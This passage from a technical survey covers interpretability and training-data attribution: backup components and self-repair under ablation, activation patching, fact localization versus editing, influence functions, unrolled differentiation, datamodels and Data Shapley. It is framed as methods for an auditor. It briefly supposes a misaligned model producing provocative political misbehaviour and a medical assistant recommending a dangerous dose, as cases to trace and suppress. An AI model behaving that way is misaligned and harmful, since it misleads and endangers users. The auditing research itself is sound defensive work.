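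Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on those three can separate them. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main components already removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. To use it, the auditor must already know the main components.

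Larger models also compensate for ablated layers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of each layer's importance in a model with 7 billion parameters. The first was the layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the answer's logit. If the final scaling step is held fixed, these effects sum to the logit, so they are a form of total accounting. The second was the marginal measure, the drop in the logit after ablating the layer.

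Ablation usually did less damage than the loss of the direct effect alone would have done. The researchers had expected it to do at least as much, since it could also disrupt later layers. After ablations in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Part of this came from another attention layer contributing more, and part from MLP layers suppressing the leading answer less than they normally do. Direct effects can also miss important components, because they count only what each component writes to the output. Early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them did a lot of damage.

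Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families compensate for the removal of an attention head on ordinary text. In their worked example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the model makes up 0.3. The compensation varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the loss. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from the final scaling step, which amplifies the remaining signals when one is removed.

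A shortfall of this kind can also occur without a backup switching on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many compensating components are counterweights, which already oppose the main component in the intact model. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the logit and a counterweight that responds to it subtracts 3. Removing the neuron also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 rather than 5, with no backup involved. Removing both still lowers the logit by only 2, whereas removing a component and its backup lowers it more than removing the component alone.

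Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened the main neurons in four models and measured how later components responded. The responses followed nearly straight lines, without the jump that would appear if a component switched on. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these counteracted the change. Zero, mean and resample ablation each remove a different amount of the signal, so they can give different results for the same component. An auditor should report which method they used and, ideally, try several strengths.

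McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that acted in the intact network or to the circuits that compensate when that layer is removed. They suggest using the theory of actual causes to approach this question. By analogy with Suzy and Billy, the layer that acted would be the cause, even if a backup would have produced the same answer.

### Patching in and patching out

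The direction of patching affects which components a test can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes two procedures that use a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. Denoising (patching in) copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising (patching out) copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the activation it replaces was necessary.

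If either of two attention heads is enough to produce the behaviour, patching in either one restores it, while patching out either one has no effect. If both heads are needed, the results are reversed. Patching out therefore measures the effect of removing a component when the others are present, and patching in measures the effect of adding it before the others. For two components that do not feed into each other, the average of a component's two results is its Shapley value.

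"Sufficient" here means sufficient given the rest of that corrupted run. The two prompts usually share most of their words, so the patched component may depend on a lot of processing common to both runs.

A successful patch can also be misleading, because it may change the answer through a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that this can happen when the patched direction combines two unrelated parts. The first part differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers, while the second could affect the output but normally stays the same. Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the first part to change the second, which then changes the answer.

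### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the place where a model stores a fact is also the best place to change it, as researchers often assume. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and located each fact by causal tracing, a form of patching in. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations in a few layers, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. They then applied an editing method called ROME at different layers to replace each fact with a false one.

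The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well when tracing placed more of the fact there (a correlation of −0.13). ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also added little with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact. It helped most when the editing task closely resembled the tracing setup, and even then it explained only another 3 per cent of the variation.

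Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where information about a fact is present as the model runs, while editing tests where a change can override that information. Many layers may be able to override what other layers have stored.

A successful edit may be poor evidence that the behaviour was located in the edited components. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that seemed to encode truthfulness. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful than a simple edit to randomly chosen heads did. When they instead trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and 5 of these edits worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

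Later results vary between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing success across the layers of one model and 0.33 in another. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied mathematical errors in which a model writes a single wrong plus or minus sign. In all five models they steered, late layers usually determined the sign. Subtracting a "sign direction" from the activations corrected 13 of 14 errors on calculus problems in Llama-3.3-70B, but the success rate ranged from 4 to 93 per cent across models and tasks. Subtracting the direction corrected almost no errors in Phi-4, where about 15 layers write the sign redundantly.

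Accurate localization can still be valuable. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models to store invented people's personal details in weights chosen in advance. Existing methods for removing knowledge targeted those weights poorly, and attacks could recover the details afterwards. When the researchers applied a simple method to the chosen weights, it erased the details well and resisted such attacks. However, their training confined the details to a small set of weights, and ordinary training may spread a fact more widely.

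*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) looked for a rule about when it helps to restrict fine-tuning to the layers that tests had identified as causing an agent's failures. Results across five model families were mixed, so an auditor has to test an edit at several locations in the model being audited.

### Integrated Gradients on internal features

Integrated Gradients can replace the single slope in a score like OpenAI's with the average slope at several points between the baseline and the actual activation. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten steps from a baseline of zero. Averaging deals with saturation, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports that it significantly improved the estimates.

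The result answers either the marginal or the total question, depending on what else moves along the path. If only one feature moves, its average slope multiplied by the distance it moves equals the effect of removing it, apart from error due to the finite number of steps. If all the features in a layer move together, the scores are shares that sum to the effect of moving the whole layer to the baseline.

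Suppose two features, a and b, both equal 1 and produce an output of min(1, a + b). The first version moves a alone from 0 to 1. This changes nothing, because b already brings the output to 1, so a scores zero. The second version moves both features together from 0 to 1. The output rises until they reach ½ and then stays flat, so each feature scores ½. The second version therefore detects redundancy that both single ablation and OpenAI's score miss, provided that both features are active. Auditors should check which version their software computes.

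Supporters also value the straight path because it stays straight whichever axes describe the activations, and a network's internal axes are partly arbitrary. The method is also faster than ablation, because a few gradient computations can score every feature in a layer, while ablation needs a separate run for each.

Critics object that slopes near the baseline may come from activations the model never produces, and question why these should help explain what it did. Some also doubt that shares need to add up when features interact. The baseline is a problem for supporters too, because feeding one layer's average activations into the next does not usually produce the next layer's average. Shares calculated at the two layers may therefore be shares of different totals. For a single feature, ablation is exact and takes less compute.

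### Evidence for suppressing or explaining a behaviour

An auditor who wants to suppress misbehaviour needs to know how often it occurs in new completions after the intervention. To test the provocative feature, the auditor should subtract it from the misaligned model, since adding it to a well-behaved model tests something else. The auditor should then repeat the search with the feature suppressed, in case other features have gained influence, and suppress those as a group. Side effects matter here because the texts that activate this feature most are long political arguments, many of them presumably legitimate. The auditor has to show only that the intervention works and does little other damage, not that the behaviour was located in the feature.

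To claim that the feature explains the misbehaviour, the auditor needs evidence from the cases where the misbehaviour occurred. The feature should have been unusually active in those cases, and patching it out should make the misbehaviour less likely. If patching it out has no effect, patching it in can show whether redundancy is hiding its role. The auditor should also apply equally well-optimised edits to random features, because Wang and Veitch showed that an edit can work almost anywhere in the model.

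These tests could support the claim that the feature contributed to the behaviour. To say that it accounts for 40 per cent of the behaviour, the auditor would need shares that add up to the whole, and would have to state the baseline and list all the contributing features.

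## Estimating the effect of one training example

An auditor who has found a feature behind some misbehaviour may next ask which training examples produced it. The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining, in which the auditor deletes one example, retrains the model and compares the two models on the output in question. The difference is that example's removal effect.

Measuring the effect of every training example by removing it and retraining the model takes one retraining per example, which is impractical for a large language model. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing each example. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into machine learning from statistics in 2017, and researchers have since applied them to language models with 52 billion parameters.

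### From a small change in weight to removal

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the model has parameters θ. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over n examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z,\theta)$$

Setting ε = 0 gives the original model, and ε = −1/n cancels z's own term, which removes it from the data. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

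$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_i,\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The result is a slope. To extrapolate to removal, multiply it by −1/n. The chain rule then gives the change in any output φ that depends on the parameters:

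$$\phi_{\text{without } z} - \phi_{\text{with } z} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The estimate is large when the example and the output depend on the same parameters, especially parameters that the rest of the data constrain only loosely.

The smallest useful case is a model with one parameter, fitted to the data {1, 2, 3, 10} with the loss ½(θ − z)². The best fit is the mean, 4. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the slope is 6. Multiplying by −¼ gives an estimated change of −1.5. Refitting to {1, 2, 3} gives 2, so the true change is −2. (The removal effect, which subtracts the other way round, is +2.)

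| Example removed | New fit | True change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +0.67 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | −2 | −1.5 |

The gap appears because the slope increases as the 10 loses weight. The exact fit at weight ε is (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), and its slope is 6/(1 + ε)², which rises from 6 at ε = 0 to about 10.7 when the 10 is fully removed. Reducing the 10's weight also reduces the total weight of the data, so each further reduction moves the fit more.

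With n examples, removing z moves the mean by −(z − mean)/(n − 1), while the estimate is −(z − mean)/n. The estimate is 75 per cent of the true change for four examples, 99 per cent for a hundred, and almost exact for a million, because removing one example among many is a very small change in weight. The gap can stay large, however much unrelated data the model has, when an example is the only evidence on some point, because removing it also removes most of the curvature in the corresponding direction.

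The estimates in the table sum to zero, and so do the true changes. Influence estimates always sum to zero at an exact optimum, because the gradients of the training examples cancel there. The estimates therefore cannot be treated as shares of the outcome.

The sign of a score also varies between papers. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) scores how giving a training example more weight changes the test loss, so a positive score marks a harmful example. Papers that score the effect of removing the example use the opposite sign.

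### What the estimate means in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the data determine a single best set of parameters and that training reaches it. Neural networks have many good solutions, and developers usually stop before reaching any of them. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of various models. They split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

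- **Warm-start gap.** Retraining from the original random parameters can lead to a quite different solution, whereas the influence function describes solutions near the current one.
- **Proximity gap.** The Hessian of a neural network often has no usable inverse, so researchers add a constant λ to its diagonal, which they call damping. This penalises movement away from the current parameters. In the example of the mean, λ = 1 would halve the estimate for the 10 to −0.75.
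- **Non-convergence gap.** Suppose training had stopped at 3 on its way to 4. Continuing without the 10 would take the fit to 2, a change of −1. But continuing with all four examples would have raised it by 1, so the comparison mixes the effect of the 10 with the effect of more training.
- **Linearization error.** This comes from extrapolating along a straight line, as in the difference between −1.5 and −2.
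- **Solver error.** A model with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, so programs can only approximate the product that involves its inverse.

In the neural networks, the first three parts were much larger than the last two. Bae and colleagues call them gaps because they come from a difference between two questions, while linearization and solver errors are mistakes in answering one question. They name the question that influence functions do answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a trained model with parameters θˢ and outputs f, it is the solution of

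$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\bigl(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\bigr) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

D is a Bregman divergence, which here measures how far each prediction has moved from the trained model's. The first term keeps the model's predictions as they were, the second pushes the model to do worse on z, and the third keeps its parameters close to where they were. When the mean is fully fitted and there is no damping, the PBRF gives 2, the same as retraining.

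In neural networks, the estimated and actual effects of deleting a training example differ. The table shows how well influence estimates ranked the 20 deletions by their effect on test loss in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits.

| Network | Rank correlation with retraining from scratch | With further training from the finished model | With the PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
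| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only twenty deletions, the correlations are rough, but the estimates correlate best with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) in every row of the table. They have almost no relation to the results of retraining from scratch.

Retraining and the PBRF both answer marginal questions. Retraining shows what the model would have been like without the example. The PBRF describes how the finished model would change if it lost its fit to that example and otherwise behaved as it does now. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which is reasonable when somebody will check each candidate. But it cannot settle whether a developer's choice to include a document led to harm, because that depends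 on what would have happened without the document.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) adopts the narrower reading. It interprets its scores as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as direct predictions of what retraining would do.

### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolled differentiation follows a change in the weight of z through the training steps, without assuming that training reached an optimum. If training used z at step k, a small reduction in its weight shifts the parameters slightly at that step, which alters every later step. Combining these effects with the chain rule gives the slope of the final parameters with respect to the weight of z. The method accounts for when the model saw the example, how large the steps were and when training stopped, but the straightforward version has to store the parameters at every step.

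Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, present a less computationally demanding method called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each, so it needs only a handful of saved checkpoints (six in the experiments). It estimates the effect of removing an example, averaged over the random orders in which training might have drawn the data.

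With one segment, SOURCE is approximately an ordinary influence function with damping λ = 1/(ηK), where η is the learning rate and K is the number of steps. A hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.1 would give λ = 0.1. Damping can therefore represent the limited time training had to move the parameters, rather than being an arbitrary fix.

Researchers usually test such methods by deleting many random subsets of the data, retraining on what is left, and computing the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, which is called the linear datamodeling score. SOURCE scored higher than earlier methods on nearly every task. Its advantage was clearest where training stopped early or took place in two stages with different data. The two-stage case matters for language models, which are trained in several stages. An ordinary influence function cannot represent the order of the stages,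 so it cannot account for later training that partly erased the effect of an early example.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, then computes the slope through that one training run exactly. It estimates how this particular model would have turned out with different data, whereas SOURCE estimates the average over runs. Fixing the run removes the part of the error that comes from chance and that no attribution method could predict.

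Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by deleting random sets of 1 per cent of the training data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses of an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlations were 0.97 and about zero. MAGIC still extrapolates in a straight line, and its accuracy fell as they deleted more data. It also needs a training process in which small changes in an example's weight have smooth effects, and many standard processes do not meet this condition. Explaining one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes a method intended to recover the scores for many outputs at once.

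Ilyas and Engstrom's language models had already been pretrained. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tried MAGIC on small language models trained from scratch on arithmetic. In a run of 30,518 steps, the slope that the method passes backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at each step until it exceeded the range the computer could store, and 45 per cent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the slope gave finite scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, which was statistically no better than chance.

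The estimates were much better over short stretches of training. Over four windows of 100 steps, their correlations with retraining were 0.86 to 0.99. This agrees with the finding in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) that this kind of error in related methods depends mainly on the learning rate and the length of the run. But the 100-step tests measured an example's effect at the end of its window, and that effect could fade before training ends.

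### Randomness between training runs

Two training runs on identical data produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Deleting one example usually has a smaller effect than changing the random seed. When Bae and colleagues removed a single example rather than a large subset, the predictions of every method they tested, including SOURCE, agreed much less with the results of retraining, partly because those results are themselves noisy.

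Averaging over seeds reduces the noise but requires many more training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a leave-one-out test of 50 examples on GPT-2 small. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, all with the same starting parameters and data order. This took 2,550 training runs on a training set of only 1,024 sequences.

The scores can also vary with the seed. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions and two other common methods gave inconsistent scores after the researchers shuffled the data. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings had a correlation of at most 0.09 between runs. These rankings had predicted retraining well in the short windows, so each was probably correct for its own run but did not apply to any other.

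As with unstable SHAP rankings, this matters less when the audit concerns one fixed model. But deciding whether to keep a document in the next training set requires estimating its average effect over possible runs, and a ranking from one run may be useless for that.

A training example can change the results of training runs without changing their average. Suppose that with a certain example in the data, every run produces a model that refuses 50 per cent of dangerous requests. Without it, half the runs produce a model that refuses 10 per cent and the other half produce one that refuses 90 per cent. The average is 50 per cent either way, but without the example the developer can't predict which kind of model a run will produce. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose measuring the change in the whole distribution of outcomes. In a small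 regression task, they found that the example with the largest effect on the average was not the one with the largest effect on the distribution. Removing the latter barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions much more uncertain.

The same paper offers some support for ordinary influence functions. It proves that, under certain assumptions, unrolled differentiation approaches them after enough training, even if there is no single best solution.

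### A test with known sources

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two ways to evaluate these methods. One checks whether a method agrees with retraining, and the other checks whether it ranks known supporting examples first. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) combined the two ideas. They used retraining to establish which kind of text had taught a model something, then checked whether influence scores pointed to that text.

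The researchers chose a property, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and split the training data into sentences with and without it. They trained one model on all the data and a second only on the sentences without the property. They kept a test item only if the first model got it right and the second got it wrong. The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

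The four grammatical properties were reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself"), words such as "anymore" that need a negative, quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars"), and word order in questions ("Which girls ran?"). In the larger models, filtering reduced accuracy on three of them to around chance or below. For words like "anymore", accuracy fell from 86 to 54 per cent in the largest model. The rule about "there" was easy to learn, and the models still largely followed it despite the filtering.

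Filtering facts had much less effect. The researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, or a fairly rare half on its own. Accuracy on facts that the data supported fell from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent for one trained on Wikipedia. There were only 52 and 261 facts that the full model got right and the filtered one did not.

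The study compared three approximations to the inverse Hessian. GradSim leaves the Hessian out and measures how similar two gradients are. TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients of the training and test sentences. K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer as a product of two smaller matrices, and is in theory the most faithful. None of the three scores depends on the size of the gradients, so they can rank sentences but cannot predict how much an output would change.

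To isolate the property, the researchers subtracted a sentence's influence on the wrong version of a test item from its influence on the right version, much as OpenAI had subtracted scores for paired completions. They then counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property. For comparison, they used BM25, a standard text-search formula that does not use the model. It scores documents by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words.

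| Property | Top ten with the property, best influence method | Compared with text search (BM25) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | Up to 86% | Influence better |
| Word order in questions | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | Up to 51% | Influence better |
| Reflexive pronouns | Up to 30% | Text search found 100% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | Up to 35% | Influence better |
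| Facts, Wikipedia | Up to 26% | Influence better |

K-FAC was the best approximation for all four grammatical properties and TrackStar for facts, with K-FAC close behind. GradSim was consistently the weakest.

The comparison on facts puts text search (BM25) at a disadvantage. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves BM25 with only the names of the countries, so it can no longer favour sentences that mention both Paris and France. It did substantially better when it ranked sentences for the correct statement alone. Influence methods, however, needed the subtraction for reflexive pronouns and for words that require a negative. An auditor who has a model's bad answer but no matching good one should expect weaker results from influence methods in those two cases.

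Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it links "boy" with a masculine form. Among the top ten sentences for Wikipedia facts under K-FAC, 19 per cent mentioned both halves of the fact and 66 per cent mentioned only one. Some of the latter may have taught the model, for instance, that "France" is a common answer. Others probably ranked highly because the scores ignore gradient size, which gives extra weight to each name in a very short sentence. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23" made up 22 per cent of the top sentences.

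The paired models show that the filtered sentences mattered as a group, but the study does not establish how many of the top ten, if any, would have changed the output when removed alone. It also used a single seed for each amount of training data.

Earlier work on larger models also found that influence often misses documents that state the relevant fact. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Laura Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which these documents were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. They also cite two studies in which BM25 was better than gradient-based methods at finding text that supports a fact. A document can corroborate a fact without having contributed to the model's output, so a miss is not necessarily an error. But an auditor looking for the document that contains a claim should start with text search.

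### Following up a high score

Suppose a medical assistant recommends a dangerous dose, and an old forum post has the highest influence score of any training document. The score is a good reason to test the post, but it does not show that the post taught the model the dose, because the score may reflect a shared drug name, a short text or random variation in one training run.

If the post was in the fine-tuning data, the auditor may have enough compute to test its effect directly by repeating the fine-tuning with and without it, using the same set of seeds for both, and counting how often the dangerous dose appears in new answers from each model. If the post was in the pretraining data, a test that needs less compute is to restart from a checkpoint saved just before training reached the post and train for a short stretch. That shows whether the post had an immediate effect, but not whether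 the effect lasted.

If removing the post changes nothing, the model may have learned the dose from many similar posts. Testing this requires the methods for groups of training data described in the next section.

Developers may also want to use influence scores to pay the owners of training data or to assign blame, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified examples could make both unfair. An auditor who cannot retrain the model can report that the post ranked first for this answer under a named method. To say that the model learned the dose from that post, the auditor would need the retraining test.

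## Measuring the effect of whole groups of training data

Safety questions about training data usually concern a kind of data rather than a single example. A developer may want to know whether stories about rebellious AI made a model more likely to misbehave, or whether it learned something dangerous from virology papers. The developer can answer such questions by measuring the group removal effect of those stories or papers.

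Suppose the training data contain ten near-copies of the forum post with the dangerous dose, and any one of them is enough to make the model recommend it. The outcome is 1 if the model recommends the dose and 0 if it does not. Removing one copy leaves nine, so each copy has a removal effect of 0, but removing all ten has an effect of 1. The Shapley value averages a copy's effect over every order in which the copies could be added. Only the first copy added changes the outcome, and each copy comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each copy's share is 1/10.

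Adding up the ten removal effects gives 0, which wrongly implies that the posts had no effect. Adding up the effects of inserting each copy into data without the others gives 10, which is ten times the true effect. The error matters in practice because a developer who deletes nine of the ten copies will not change the model's behaviour.

### Fitting a formula to many training runs

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022. A datamodel predicts how a model will turn out from a list of the data in its training set. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, describe the general procedure:

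1. Divide the training data into d units, such as examples, documents or sources.
2. Train a separate model on each of many random selections of units, and record the outcome.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the units present.

The original version is linear, like ContextCite's formula for passages in a prompt, and copies cause the same problem. If each selection keeps a unit with probability ½, each of the ten posts gets a weight of (½)⁹, or 1/512. The formula predicts that removing all ten will change the outcome by 0.02, but the true change is 1. Treating the ten posts as one unit solves the problem, since that unit's weight is 1, but the auditor has to know in advance which posts belong together.

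Training hundreds of models takes a lot of compute. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) instead learns small adjustments to one model's activations, each of which imitates the effect of training on one subset of the data. Its largest experiment used 1,000 subsets to score about 11.4 million examples. Scoring so many examples from so few subsets is possible only if few examples matter for any one answer and their effects are additive, and the paper states both assumptions. The training procedure also penalises adjustments that respond non-additively, so the method is poorly suited to finding redundancy.

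Heidari and colleagues drop the additive assumption. With z_j equal to 1 if post j is present and 0 if it is not, the exact formula for the ten posts is

$$v(z) = 1 - (1-z_1)(1-z_2)\cdots(1-z_{10})$$

This formula has 1,023 terms when multiplied out, including one that involves all ten posts, so a formula limited to pairs cannot reproduce it. Before expansion, however, it is just a constant and one product. A tensor network datamodel takes advantage of this by fitting a sum of a few products, in which each unit contributes one simple factor to each product. With R products and d units, it needs 2dR numbers, or 40 for the ten posts when R = 2. A second version links the units in a chain.

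To test this, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on subsets of 24 groups of data. Each question required three steps of arithmetic, and several groups taught the same step, so groups teaching the same step could replace each other, while groups teaching different steps were needed together. The researchers fitted each formula to 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible subsets. The errors in the two columns are on different scales.

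| Fitted formula | Error on unseen subsets | Error when every source for one step is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| Up to pairs | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| Up to triples | 0.342 | 3.869 |
| Tensor network (chain) | 0.071 | 1.395 |

The chain cut the error on unseen subsets by 89 per cent, but it cut the error on group removal, the one that matters for deleting a kind of data, by only 49 per cent. The formula with triples did much better than the linear one on unseen subsets but worse on group removal. An auditor should therefore check a datamodel's predictions for the removal of whole groups.

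The researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on examples about sport and music, a task they designed to have strong interactions. The linear formula explained 58 per cent of the variation between subsets, and a single tensor network explained 67 per cent. On a news-classification task the gains were small, and simpler formulas often did as well or better.

### Correcting influence estimates for groups

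Influence functions need no retraining, but the standard estimate for a group is just the sum of the estimates for its members. This sum misestimates both how far the model's parameters move and how the outcome responds to that movement.

The one-parameter model from the previous section shows both errors. When it is fitted to ten 1s, which stand for the near-copies, and one 0, its parameter θ is the mean of those values, 0.909. The outcome is the loss on a test question whose answer is 1, given by ½(θ − 1)². Removing the ten copies lowers θ to 0 and raises the loss by 0.496, but the summed influence estimates predict a rise of only 0.0075.

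Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct the response of the outcome. Let δ be the estimated movement of the parameters when the group is removed, and let H_f be the curvature of the outcome f. Their estimate is

$$f_{\text{without group}} - f_{\text{with group}} \approx \nabla f^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_f\,\delta$$

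The first term is the usual sum. The second expands into one term for each pair of examples. Where the outcome curves upwards, a pair's term is positive if the two examples move the model in similar ways. For classifiers, the paper proves that similar examples with the same label are redundant, while similar examples with different labels make each other more valuable because they show where the boundary lies.

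In the one-parameter model, the extra term raises the estimate only to 0.011. The influence function estimates a movement of −0.083, while the true movement is −0.909. It underestimates the movement because it calculates the effect of one copy while the other nine still constrain the fit, then multiplies by ten.

*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) corrects the movement instead. Removing data also removes the curvature those data gave to the training loss, so the method subtracts that curvature. It also splits the group into clusters and scales each cluster's effect separately. In the one-parameter model this gives the exact movement, but the method still assumes that the outcome changes linearly with the movement.

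| Estimate | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Sum of single influences | 0.0075 |
| With the pairwise term | 0.011 |
| With the corrected movement | 0.083 |
| With both | 0.496 |
| Actual refitting | 0.496 |

Using both corrections gives an exact answer here only because every curve is a parabola, which isn't the case in real networks. Heo and colleagues combined their own pairwise term with an older correction to the parameter movement by Samyadeep Basu and colleagues. The added correction made little difference or made the estimates much worse.

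The main test compared the estimates with the results of retraining from scratch without groups of similar examples. It covered six settings, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. The plain sum's correlation with the true effects ranged from strong to almost zero. Adding the pairwise term raised the correlation by up to 0.67 and gave the best ranking of groups in all six settings.

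The evidence from Choi and colleagues is weaker because they compared their estimates with the PBRF, not with retraining. Their R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, rose from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression model with 30 per cent of its data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a ResNet-9 with 1 per cent removed. They also chose the groups at random, so the test provides little evidence about near-copies. The clusters are useful in their own right, since a group effect near zero may come from two subgroups with opposite effects.

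Heo and colleagues also used their interaction-aware method to choose data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Each method they compared picked 5 per cent of about 270,000 examples. The model averaged 63.0 over seven tasks when fine-tuned on randomly chosen examples, 57.3 on those with the highest individual influence scores, and 66.9 on those chosen by the interaction-aware method. Choosing by individual scores can be worse than choosing at random because the top examples tend to resemble one another.

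Skipping similar examples makes sense when choosing a training set, but a list of data to delete should include them, because one remaining copy may preserve the behaviour. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a subset by how much more uncertain the model's answer becomes without it. The same caution applies here because the fast version of the method favours varied examples. The fast version's score for a single example also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the example encouraged or discouraged the behaviour.

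### Paying for data and choosing what to delete

Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2019, applies Shapley's formula to training data. The outcome v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the data in S, and the baseline is the performance with no data.

A document's share depends on the other data present. The forum post would have a share of 1 if it were the only source of the dose, 1/10 if there were nine copies of it, and 1/11 if there were ten, even though its text would be the same in each case.

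Splitting credit equally among copies is reasonable when the data are useful and a buyer has to pay for them. Ten copies of a fact are worth no more than one, and the shares add up to exactly the value the buyer received. If payment were based on the effect of removing each copy, all ten owners would get nothing. The same shares are misleading when deciding what to delete, because they suggest that removing five copies would halve the problem, when it would do nothing.

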